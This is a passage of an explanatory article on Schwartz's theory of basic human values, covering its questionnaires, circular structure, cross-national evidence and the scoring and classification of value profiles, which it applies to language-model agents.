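# Schwartz's Circle of Basic Values as a Way to Specify and Classify the Value Profiles of Language-Model Agents

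## Schwartz's ten basic values and how they are measured in people

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the theory of basic human values in 1992. The theory sorts what people consider important in life into ten broad goals, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle with compatible goals next to each other and conflicting goals on opposite sides. Psychologists have used it ever since to compare individuals and nations. AI researchers use it to describe which goals a language model prioritises, and sometimes to set those priorities.

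A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. A language-model agent also takes actions over several steps, through tools such as a web browser or inside a simulated environment. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. An agent that buys supplies for a company might have to choose between the cheapest seller and one that treats its workers well. In Schwartz's scheme, this is a choice between power, which includes wealth, and universalism, which includes the welfare of strangers.

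### What Schwartz means by a value

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and guides how a person lives. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which he first wrote in 2003 for the European Social Survey, lists six features that he finds in most theorists' accounts of values. Values are beliefs tied to feelings, so people who prize independence get upset when someone threatens it. They refer to goals. They apply across settings, so that honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides action because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security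 and benevolence while sacrificing some hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. In everyday decisions, Schwartz (2022) writes, people become aware of their values mainly when two that they cherish conflict.

Values are broader than attitudes, which are judgements about particular objects (a party, a law, a neighbour), and norms, which concern how to behave in particular kinds of situation. Survey researchers have often tried to infer values from attitudes, and Schwartz shows how this can go wrong. Ronald Inglehart's four-question scale classes people as "materialist" or "postmaterialist" by the goals they choose for their country, one of which is fighting rising prices. In 1999 Clarke and colleagues replaced that item with one about creating jobs, and the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item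 produced more when inflation was high. People's answers reflected the state of the economy at least as much as their basic values.

Traits also differ from values in that a trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, whereas a value is something the person finds important. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) tells the two apart by whether people use them to justify actions. People treat their values as reasons and justify actions by them, but they usually cite traits only to explain what they did.

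### The ten values

The table defines each basic value by its central goal, as Schwartz does in *Basic Human Values*. Later work divided some of the ten into narrower values, which the last column lists with definitions condensed from Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021).

| Basic value | Central goal | Higher-order value | Narrower values |
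|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action: choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change | Thought (cultivating one's own ideas); action (deciding one's own acts) |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Undivided |
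| Achievement | Personal success, shown through competence by social standards | Self-enhancement | Undivided |
| Power | Status and prestige; control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance (control over people); resources (control through wealth and other means) |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Personal (safety of one's surroundings); societal (stability of the wider society) |
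| Conformity | Restraint of acts and impulses likely to upset others or break social expectations | Conservation | Rules (obeying laws and formal duties); interpersonal (not upsetting people) |
| Tradition | Respect for and commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Undivided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Self-transcendence | Dependability (being someone the group can trust); caring (devotion to its members' welfare) |
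| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Concern (equality and justice for all); tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself); nature (preserving the environment) |

The four higher-order values form two opposed pairs. Openness to change covers independence and readiness for new experience, while its opposite, conservation, covers order, self-restriction and resistance to change. Self-enhancement is the pursuit of one's own interests, including success and dominance relative to others. Its opposite, self-transcendence, is concern for other people's interests.

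Some of the ten values are easy to confuse, and Schwartz explains how they differ. Achievement and power both concern social esteem, but people pursue achievement by performing well in concrete interactions and power by holding a dominant position in the wider social system. Conformity means deferring to people one meets often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas handed down from the past. Benevolence and conformity can both lead someone to help, but a benevolent person helps out of their own concern for the other's welfare, while a conforming person helps to avoid trouble. Benevolence covers only the people one knows, and universalism extends beyond them.

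Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement, so researchers who sort the values into four broad categories must choose where to place it. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) examined its correlations in 49 cultural groups and placed it under openness to change, because it correlated more closely with that category in most of the groups.

### Where the ten come from

Schwartz derives the values from three requirements that he thinks everyone has to meet: the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Nobody can meet all of these alone, so people have to communicate about their goals in order to pursue them together, and in his account they do this by expressing the goals as values. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third requirements, because people can't interact smoothly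 or keep a group together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the biological need for mastery and the need for autonomy in social interaction.

For people, the theory's claim to universality rests on these three requirements, whatever they might mean for a program without a body. If everyone faces them, people everywhere should recognise the values that address them.

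Schwartz concedes that no test can settle whether the ten values cover everything, but he has some evidence that they do. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the questionnaire was missing for their own culture. Schwartz's team assigned each new item to one of the ten values in advance, so the prediction could have failed, but the new items correlated as expected with the established items for that value. Schwartz also argues that a missing value would leave a hole in the maps that researchers draw from people's answers, and that no large hole has appeared. This is weaker support, because the theory specifies only the order of the values around the circle and not the distances between them, so a missing value might not leave a visible gap.

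### Ten, four or nineteen

The circle could be divided into more or fewer than ten values. In 1992 Schwartz described the values as a continuum and wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". Later papers compare the circle to the colour wheel, on which red shades into orange. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) observed in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that studies nevertheless continued to treat the ten values as separate.

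Schwartz and his colleagues later refined the theory by dividing the circle into 19 values. They considered whether the parts of each value's definition expressed different motives, and looked for signs of a split in maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries and in earlier factor analyses. Self-direction split clearly into thought and action. Stimulation did not split, although its definition names excitement, novelty and challenge, because the items for all three sat together in one narrow region. Hedonism still lies on a border between higher-order values, as do two new values, face and humility. Face, the protection of one's public image, lies between self-enhancement and conservation and includes what was the "prestige" part of power. Humility, the recognition of one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, lies between conservation and self-transcendence. The researchers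 then tested the 19 values with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. They could distinguish all 19 in the responses, and the results largely supported the predicted order.

Dividing values into narrower categories can change a study's conclusion. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal safety did not predict it at all. A single score for "security" would have hidden this difference. A researcher with a broad question, though, may do better with four scores than with 19. Schwartz now says explicitly that researchers may divide the circle into as many or as few categories as is useful. So a study that scores a language model on four values uses the same theory as one that scores it on 19, and their results may differ only because of the number of categories.

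### The questionnaires

Schwartz built four main instruments. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists abstract terms, each with a short explanation, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate every term as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Adolescents and people with little schooling found the survey hard.

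The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures people's values without using the word "value". Respondents read short descriptions of people and judge how much each person is like them. "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" represents conformity. The scale has six labelled points, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Only two of the six express dissimilarity, because most people think it desirable to hold values and so use the upper end more. Respondents compare the other person with themselves, rather than themselves with the other person, so that they focus on the one thing they know about that person. Schwartz reasons that if they started from themselves, they would think of many features of their own that the portrait lacks and might miss the similarity in values.

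The method assumes that respondents who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in another person. This seems to hold well enough for people. Schwartz's team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

The questionnaire has three versions. Most portraits in the PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21, which the European Social Survey uses, are two sentences long. The PVQ-RR was written for the 19 values, with three one-sentence portraits for each, and can also be scored for the original ten. The table draws on Schwartz and, for reliability, on Schwartz and Cieciuch.

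| Questionnaire | Items | Item form | Scale | Mean reliability, ten values | Samples separating all ten | Samples separating at least eight, with one neighbouring pair mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | Abstract term and gloss | −1 to 7 | 0.61 | 30% of 49 | 76% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Portrait, two sentences | 1 to 6 | 0.64 | 44% of 97 | 88% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Portrait, two sentences | 1 to 6 | 0.57 | 79% of 71 | 96% |
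| PVQ-RR | 57 | Portrait, one sentence | 1 to 6 | 0.76 | 80% of 90 | 92% |

Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 as people answer the items for one value more consistently. Schwartz and Cieciuch treat 0.60 as the threshold for a value with only three items. The PVQ-21 falls below that on average, as expected with about two items per value. The PVQ-RR is the most reliable, in data from 53,472 people, but achievement passed 0.60 in only 27 of the 49 groups and humility in only four. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* also reports low reliability for humility, with an alpha below 0.50 at every age up to 40.

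The figures on separation come from multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. A sample separates all ten values if the items for each value occupy a separate region. In most SVS samples, the items for at least two values, usually neighbours, shared a region, as one would expect if there are no sharp boundaries between values.

The PVQ-21 looks much better on this count than it should, because its samples all had more than 1,000 respondents and came from relatively developed countries, and both conditions make the map clearer. Most samples for the other questionnaires had between 150 and 300 respondents. Confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers fit a model that assigns each item to one value in advance, gives worse results. Researchers using it on PVQ-21 data could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring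 pairs. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, even those seven lacked the property needed to compare national averages safely, because the same score may reflect different levels of a value in two countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch could not establish that property for the PVQ-RR either. They did find, with some reservations about self-enhancement, that the values mean much the same thing across groups, which allows researchers to compare how values correlate with other things.

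A person's value scores also depend on the questionnaire. When Israeli students completed both the SVS and a PVQ, their two scores for the same value correlated at 0.67 for security and 0.60 for power, but only 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. The analysis held each student's average rating constant to correct for some people's tendency to rate everything high. Another way to correct for this is to subtract each respondent's average from their ratings.

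All four instruments depend on self-report, and people may claim values that they do not act on. Schwartz responds by listing behaviours that the ten values predict in the expected direction, including voting, delinquency, choice of university subject and environmental behaviour. He adds that in Finland and Israel, people's tendency to present themselves in a good light was unrelated to how important they said their values were. The list is good evidence that people's answers have some connection with their behaviour, but because Schwartz selected the supporting findings himself, it is much less informative about how strong that connection is.

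## Why some values are compatible and others conflict

Schwartz derives the order of the values around the circle from the consequences of acting on them. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) assumes that acting on one value has psychological, practical and social consequences that make other values easier or harder to pursue. If these consequences recur in most people's lives, they should produce a pattern in what people say is important to them.

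### From single actions to a circle

Schwartz expects that, in most people's lives, achievement will fit with power but conflict with benevolence, because the conflict comes from the goals themselves. For example, someone who wants to succeed at work may spend the evening on their own project instead of helping a colleague who has fallen behind. This serves achievement but gets in the way of benevolence. It may also serve power, by leading to a promotion that brings authority over other people.

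People then adjust their priorities to their circumstances. According to Schwartz, they usually give more importance to values they can readily attain and less to values they can't pursue. People whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for instance, come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. Other people's reactions also affect priorities. Where conventional gender stereotypes prevail, people are likely to approve of a woman who pursues benevolence and disapprove of one who pursues power. So someone who keeps acting on one value at the expense of another should come to care less about the other.

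Power and security are exceptions, because people want them more when they can't have them. People who suffer economic hardship or social upheaval value both more than people who live in comfort. The tendency of people to adjust their values to what they can attain therefore can't explain the whole circle.

Across a population, people who give one value high priority should tend to give high priority to compatible values and low priority to conflicting ones. Multidimensional scaling would then place compatible values next to each other on a map. But the values would form a circle only if each one blends into the next and the last blends into the first.

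### What neighbouring values share

Schwartz names a motive that each pair of neighbours has in common.

| Neighbours | Shared motive |
|---|---|
| Self-direction and stimulation | Interest in novelty and mastery for their own sake |
| Stimulation and hedonism | Desire for pleasant arousal |
| Hedonism and achievement | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Achievement and power | Social superiority and esteem |
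| Power and security | Controlling relationships and resources to ward off uncertainty |
| Security and conformity | Protecting order and harmony in relationships |
| Conformity and tradition | Subordinating oneself to expectations that society imposes |
| Tradition and benevolence | Devotion to one's own group |
| Benevolence and universalism | Concern for others over selfish interests |
| Universalism and self-direction | Reliance on one's own judgement and comfort with diversity |

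Schwartz adds two pairs that are not next to each other in this list. Benevolence and conformity both call for behaviour that keeps close relationships going, and tradition and security both preserve social arrangements that give life some certainty. These pairs arise because conformity and tradition share one sector of the circle, so each borders both security and benevolence.

Conformity and tradition share a sector because they have the same broad goal and differ mainly in whom or what a person defers to. Tradition lies farther from the centre, which Schwartz attributes to its stronger conflict with the values on the opposite side of the circle. This arrangement contradicted an earlier version of his theory, which he revised after tradition appeared outside conformity on a map averaged over his first 36 samples.

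Two links in the table, one between power and security and the other between universalism and self-direction, connect the values that concern a person's own interests to those that concern other people. Without them, the values would form two separate groups instead of a circle. These two links also have the weakest support in the data.

### The main oppositions

Openness to change conflicts with conservation whenever doing something new or independent means giving up something settled. A nurse who thinks she has found a better way to organise the ward can try it, which expresses self-direction, or follow the procedure her superiors expect, which expresses conformity. Parents of small children often give up risky activities, choosing security over stimulation. Stimulation conflicts with tradition when a couple want to spend a religious holiday trekking somewhere new but would have to miss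 the family meal.

Self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence when one person's gain leaves someone else worse off. Examples are the colleague who needed help and a landlord who could charge poor tenants more, which would serve power but go against universalism. Hedonism conflicts most clearly with tradition, for example when a religion's practices include fasting. Schwartz thinks people nearly everywhere experience the conflicts between power and universalism and between hedonism and tradition.

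A person can still pursue conflicting values. A landlord may bargain hard all week and give money to a refugee charity on Sunday. Schwartz claims that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, but can't pursue them in a single act.

### Two further principles

Schwartz later described two more contrasts that help order the circle. One is between personal and social focus. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly govern how people express their own interests and characteristics, while benevolence, universalism, tradition, conformity and security mainly govern how they relate to others. Security and universalism lie on the boundaries between these two groups because their goals also regulate how people pursue their own interests.

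The other contrast, between growth and self-protection, concerns anxiety. People pursue conformity, tradition, security and power partly to cope with an uncertain world by avoiding conflict, preserving the existing order or trying to control threats. Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express motives free of anxiety. Achievement belongs to both groups, because meeting a social standard can calm a person's worries and confirm their sense of competence.

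These contrasts divide the circle differently from the two main axes. Openness to change and self-transcendence are neighbours on the circle and both express growth, but openness to change has a personal focus and self-transcendence has a social one. Conservation and self-enhancement are both self-protective, but they differ in whose interests they serve. Two values can therefore conflict even if they aren't at opposite ends of a main axis.

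### Distances between values

To find these pairs, we can place the ten values at equal steps around a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism. Tradition has its own step here. The distance between two values is the number of steps along the shorter arc, divided by five, the largest possible number. Achievement and benevolence are five steps apart, so their distance is 1.0. Stimulation and tradition are six steps apart in one direction and four in the other, so their distance is 0.8.

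The ten values form 45 pairs, with five at distance 1.0 and ten at each of the distances 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A researcher could instead identify conflicts from the two main axes, by pairing each openness value with each conservation value and each self-enhancement value with each self-transcendence value. With hedonism left out because it belongs partly to two groups, this gives six pairs on the first axis and four on the second.

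| Distance | Opposed on a main axis | Not opposed on a main axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Self-direction–security; stimulation–conformity; achievement–benevolence; power–universalism | Hedonism–tradition |
| 0.8 | Self-direction–conformity; stimulation–security; stimulation–tradition; achievement–universalism; power–benevolence | Hedonism–conformity; hedonism–benevolence; self-direction–power; achievement–tradition; security–universalism |
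| 0.6 | Self-direction–tradition | Nine other pairs |

Nine of the ten axis pairs are among the 15 most distant pairs. The tenth pair, self-direction and tradition, is only 0.6 apart, although it is a standard example of openness conflicting with conservation. This is partly because tradition has its own step. If tradition and conformity shared a sector, they would be equally far from self-direction.

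The axes leave out six distant pairs of values. Three of these pairs involve hedonism, and the axes would include two of those three if hedonism were classed as openness to change. Security and universalism are 0.8 apart, but the axes show no conflict between them because they belong to neighbouring higher-order values, conservation and self-transcendence. Yet people who want their country to admit more refugees and people who fear for its stability could easily see a conflict. The two further principles explain both readings, since security and universalism share a social focus, but security is self-protective and universalism expresses growth. Self-direction and power share a personal focus, but power is self-protective and self-direction expresses growth.

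So a researcher who builds dilemmas for people or language models from "opposed values" will get different dilemmas depending on the method. The decimals are also more precise than the theory, which fixes only the order of the values, so a distance of 0.8 doesn't mean twice as much conflict as 0.4.

### A prediction about everything else

If values form a circle, their correlations with any outside variable, such as voting for a left-wing party, should fall steadily in both directions around the circle from the most positive to the most negative. Schwartz supposes that universalism has the most positive correlation and security the most negative. The correlations should then decline through benevolence, tradition and conformity on one side, and through self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power on the other. The values with the most positive and most negative correlations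 need not be exactly opposite each other on the circle, as in this example.

The correlations of values with attitudes and behaviour often follow the order of the circle. Schwartz reports that religiosity usually correlates most positively with tradition and least positively, or most negatively, with hedonism. Readiness to adopt innovations such as the internet correlated positively with stimulation and its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, and negatively with conformity, tradition and security. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people rated their agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with hedonism and universalism. Under the theory, stimulation and self-direction must then correlate positively too, because they lie between hedonism and universalism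 on the side away from conformity and tradition.

The prediction is useful because a researcher who has good reasons for choosing the top and bottom values can use it to derive expectations about the other eight. It is weaker as a test of the theory because Schwartz treats departures from the pattern as signs that several motives influence the behaviour or that special conditions apply. A researcher can therefore explain away almost any single misfit.

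### Evidence across people and countries

The first large body of evidence came from 25,863 respondents in 97 samples, mostly of teachers and university students, across 44 countries. For each sample, Schwartz mapped the items of the Schwartz Value Survey and checked whether each value lay in the expected place. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence appeared in 94.

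The exact order was much less regular. Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn each observed order into the predicted one, counting half a swap for moving tradition behind conformity. Ten samples needed no swaps, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample needed significantly fewer swaps than he would expect from a random order. European and other Western samples matched the predicted order better than East Asian and South American ones, although Brazilian students matched it perfectly. Schwartz concluded that the two axes are nearly universal, but that the precise order of all ten values is not. He has since reported the same basic structure in samples from 67 countries.

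These maps leave room for judgement, because researchers draw the boundaries between regions themselves. The scaling method may also favour the theory. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, cite earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. For a stricter test, they fitted a model in which the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows towards 180 degrees. Their data were 318 correlation tables from 65 countries, covering 251,239 people. Because the tables differed so much, they first grouped them into eight clusters with similar patterns.

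Three clusters, with about half of the respondents, fitted the model and had nearly the predicted order. Two clusters, with more than a third of the respondents, clearly did not fit. In both, the values fell into two groups, with openness to change and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. One of these two clusters consisted mainly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, while the other drew on many regions. Neither region nor questionnaire alone can explain the poor fit, since other Eastern European samples belonged to a cluster whose order was close to the predicted one, and German-speaking and Nordic samples from the same survey fitted well.

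Even the three good clusters depart from the theory in ways that affect the distances above. In the cluster closest to the predicted order, tradition and conformity lay in clearly different directions from the centre, so they did not share a sector. The other two had wide gaps between power and security and between stimulation and universalism. These gaps push the five socially focused values together, so the distance between security and universalism would be less than 0.8.

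An independent questionnaire provides some evidence that the circle is not just a product of Schwartz's own items. In *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values*, Borg, Hermann and colleagues compared the PVQ with the IRVS, a German scale that sociologists had developed from a different theory. When they analysed both using the standard method for the PVQ, the results were similar and stable. The IRVS results also suggested a further basic value, "peace of mind".

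### Where the circle flattens

The two failing clusters suggest that in some places the contrast between personal and social focus dominates and the contrast between growth and self-protection almost disappears. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how much of the variation in people's answers each contrast accounted for in 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. The personal–social contrast accounted for 10% to 29%. The growth–protection contrast accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, and it was below 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The growth–protection share correlated at 0.76 with an index of socioeconomic development.

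Schwartz and two colleagues had already found this tendency and wrote that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall object to "somewhat" because, they argue, the structure in such countries is an ellipse or even a line, which would mean that the circle is not universal.

In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) measured the correlations between higher-order values in 376 samples from 104 countries, using centred scores (each rating minus the person's average rating). Opposed values correlated negatively in every sample, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.86 for openness to change and conservation, and from −0.26 to −0.76 for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Some neighbouring values also correlated negatively. Openness to change and self-transcendence did so in 375 of the 376 samples, as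 did conservation and self-enhancement. These negative correlations between neighbours were weaker in richer countries, but the strength of the two oppositions did not depend on national income after controlling for schooling.

Centring is partly why these correlations are negative. If four scores always add up to zero and vary equally, their correlations must average −1/3, whatever people's values are. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations became positive, even between opposed values, but their rank order was similar. The negative signs are therefore less informative than the order, which supports the main oppositions whether or not the scores are centred.

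A habit of agreeing with every item might also explain some of the flattening. In Strack and Dobewall's data, samples with more of this habit tended to have a weaker growth–protection contrast (a correlation of −0.71). Rudnev and colleagues doubt that measurement problems explain the pattern, because it recurred with three instruments. They suggest that people who worry about survival concentrate on self-protective goals, while prosperity allows a wider range of priorities. This recurrence makes a real difference between countries likely, but two of the instruments use the same kind of portrait, and none rules out response habits.

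### Evidence within individuals

All these correlations compare people with one another, but Schwartz's argument is about conflicts that each person experiences. Values could correlate across people for other reasons. For example, if some families teach their children both tradition and conformity while others teach neither, the two values will correlate even if nobody has noticed that they are compatible.

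Borg, Bardi and Schwartz therefore tested whether the circle also describes individuals. They used an unfolding model, which places people and values on the same map, with each person closer to the values they rate as more important. The model doesn't assume a circle, so the values could take any arrangement that fits the ratings (Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*). The five samples were 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults, two groups of British students (327 and 69) and 75 Iranian students. In all five, the values formed a circle in largely the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. When Borg and Bardi reanalysed the samples without centring the ratings, the map needed a third dimension for people's average ratings, but the values still formed a circle.

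This is good evidence that the circle describes individuals as well as group averages, at least in Britain, where most of the respondents lived. There were too few Iranian students to show much about poorer countries. Rudnev and colleagues describe a separate European test by Gollan and Witte, in which the circle fitted more than 70% of respondents quite well but did worse in Southern and Eastern Europe. The regional weakness therefore appears in individuals' own value profiles as well as in comparisons between people.

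Evidence from behaviour bears more directly on the first steps of the argument. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* reports a study that measured the values behind 13,873 acts by 374 people in daily life. The values formed the circle when people had acted voluntarily but not when they had no choice, as expected if the structure comes from choosing between goals. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues add causal evidence in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. In their experiment, changing one set of values made compatible values more important to participants and incompatible values less important.

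A rival explanation is that people give similar ratings to values with similar meanings. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to compare what different values mean, without asking how important they were. In one task, 109 students rated the similarity of 16 values, two at a time, from 0 to 100. The resulting maps broadly resembled Schwartz's circle. A language model that had learned only the meanings of the words could therefore reproduce much of the circle without ever having had to choose between two goals. For people, meaning is probably only part of the explanation. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the similarity of two values' meanings correlated only modestly (−0.26) with the difference in their importance ratings. Similarity of meaning also doesn't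 easily explain why the circle appeared only for voluntary acts.

### Ranking two opposed values high

In Schwartz's theory, opposing values tend to conflict, but individuals can depart from this pattern. Coelho and colleagues give the example of family doctors, who presumably need both achievement and benevolence to succeed. These values lie on opposite sides of the circle, but among such doctors they might even appear next to each other.

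People commonly rate opposed values highly. In Borg and Bardi's five samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten uncentred scores were positive, so people who rated one value highly tended to rate most others highly too. The circle mainly describes which values people put first. An unfolding map with a perfect circle has no place for someone whose two top values are exact opposites, because moving towards one means moving away from the other, and at the centre all ten are equally close. A doctor who puts achievement and benevolence above all other values would therefore fit the map badly. She could still hold both sincerely and act on each of them most days, and would have to choose only when they conflicted in a single decision, such as whether to leave a patient to give a lecture.

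## What a value profile is and how profiles are classified

A value profile is the relative importance of the ten basic values for one person, model or agent. Researchers write it as ten numbers in a fixed order so they can compare profiles. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), for example, uses this format for the questionnaire answers of both people and language models.

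The numbers have to show relative importance because a single rating means little by itself. Suppose two people both rate power at 4 on a six-point scale, but the first rates the other nine values at 5 and the second rates them at 2. Power is the first person's lowest priority and the second person's highest. Researchers usually need to know a person's priorities because, as Schwartz argues, acting on one value usually means sacrificing another. They can ask people to rank the values or derive priorities from ratings, which also record absolute importance.

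### From ratings to centred scores

Suppose a respondent called Ana gives the ratings below. They add up to 39, so her average is 3.9. Subtracting that average from each rating gives her centred scores. The calculation is the same for a language model.

| | Self-direction | Stimulation | Hedonism | Achievement | Power | Security | Conformity | Tradition | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
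| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Centred score | +1.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, publishes slightly different scoring instructions for the 21-item portrait questionnaire. Users subtract the average of all 21 items instead of the average of the ten value scores. Universalism counts for more in the item average because it has three items and every other value has two. If Ana gave the same rating to every item within a value, her 21 ratings would average 4.0, and each centred score would be 0.1 lower. The differences between her values would stay the same, but achievement would now be exactly average instead of slightly above. Anyone who compares a model's scores with published human scores therefore needs to subtract the same kind of average that was used for the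 human scores.

### What centring does to the numbers

Ana's ten centred scores add up to zero, so one can't rise unless others fall. Suppose she comes to care more about tradition and raises its rating from 2 to 4, while her other ratings stay the same. Her average rises by 0.2, so her centred score for tradition rises by only 1.8, and each of the other nine falls by 0.2. Self-direction, which conflicts with tradition, and conformity, which is compatible with it, both appear to have lost importance, although Ana hasn't changed her mind about either. An experiment that raises one value in a person or a model and reports only centred scores will therefore show opposing values falling, even if their ratings didn't change.

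Centring also creates negative correlations across respondents, as it did for the four higher-order values. Centred scores have the same sum for every respondent, so the covariances between them must cancel out their variances. If *k* centred scores vary equally, their average correlation must therefore be −1/(*k* − 1). For ten values the average is −0.11, even if every pair correlated positively before centring, so a correlation of −0.1 between two centred values is no evidence that they conflict.

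The fixed sum also makes one score redundant, because the other nine determine it. Scores with a fixed sum are called ipsative, and Gómez and Carvajal (2012) explain in *Factor analysis of ipsative data* that standard factor analysis can't handle this redundancy. GESIS therefore recommends raw ratings for studying how values relate to one another and for regressions that use several values as predictors. It recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating values with other variables.

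### The dispute over raw and centred scores

Researchers disagree about what a person's average rating means. Those who centre ratings usually think the average reflects a habit of using the high or low end of the scale, which they want to remove. *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (Rudnev, 2020) connects centring with the definition of values as something people order by importance.

Borg and Bardi think the average rating may also be informative. Someone who rates all ten values highly may be more "value-guided", meaning that values in general matter more in their life. In data from 54,673 Europeans, the average rating correlated at 0.17 to 0.24 with four measures of well-being, such as optimism and a sense of direction in life, but at only 0.07 to 0.11 with religiosity, attendance at religious services and meeting friends. This fits their idea, but people answered two of the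 well-being questions by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so a habit of agreeing could explain part of the result.

The choice between raw and centred ratings can change a study's findings considerably. In the same data, the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life was 0.23 with raw ratings but only 0.11 after centring. Tradition's correlation with good health went from −0.10 to −0.22. Borg and Bardi also cite a meta-analysis in which power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.25 in studies with raw ratings and −0.57 in those with centred ratings. Raw ratings measure how much people value power, while centred ratings measure how much they value it compared with their other values.

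Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre ratings by subtracting each person's average from them. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes a compromise in which researchers keep the ratings as they are and add each person's average to the analysis as a separate variable. The choice often makes no difference when classifying a single profile, because subtracting the same number from all ten ratings keeps their order and the differences between them the same.

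### Higher-order scores and position on the circle

A higher-order score is the average rating of the values in one of the four groups. If hedonism belongs to none of the groups, Ana scores 6.0 on self-transcendence, 3.0 on self-enhancement, 4.5 on openness to change and 3.0 on conservation. The scores have to be averages because the groups differ in size. Ana's two openness ratings and three conservation ratings both add up to 9, so comparing sums would suggest that she has no preference between the two groups.

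Subtracting each group from its opposite gives Ana's position on the two main axes:

- Self-transcendence minus self-enhancement is 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0.
- Openness to change minus conservation is 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5. If hedonism counts as openness, her openness score falls to 4.0 and the difference to 1.0.

*Asset-Based, Sustainable Local Economic Development*, for example, includes one such difference, "resultant self-transcendence", in its analysis of how people want their communities to make decisions.

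If we draw the two axes at right angles and on the same scale, Ana's direction from the centre is about 27 degrees from the self-transcendence pole, towards openness (the angle whose tangent is 1.5/3.0). With hedonism counted as openness, the angle is about 18 degrees. If the ten values are evenly spaced around the circle, universalism lies 18 degrees from that pole and self-direction 54 degrees, so Ana is closest to universalism either way.

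Her distance from the centre is 3.4, or 3.2 with hedonism included. This distance measures how strongly she prefers one side of the circle to the other, which the angle alone does not show.

### Five ways to classify a profile

Two more respondents, Ben and Cleo, show what information each classification method loses. Both have the same average rating as Ana, so centring does not affect the comparison.

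| | Self-direction | Stimulation | Hedonism | Achievement | Power | Security | Conformity | Tradition | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
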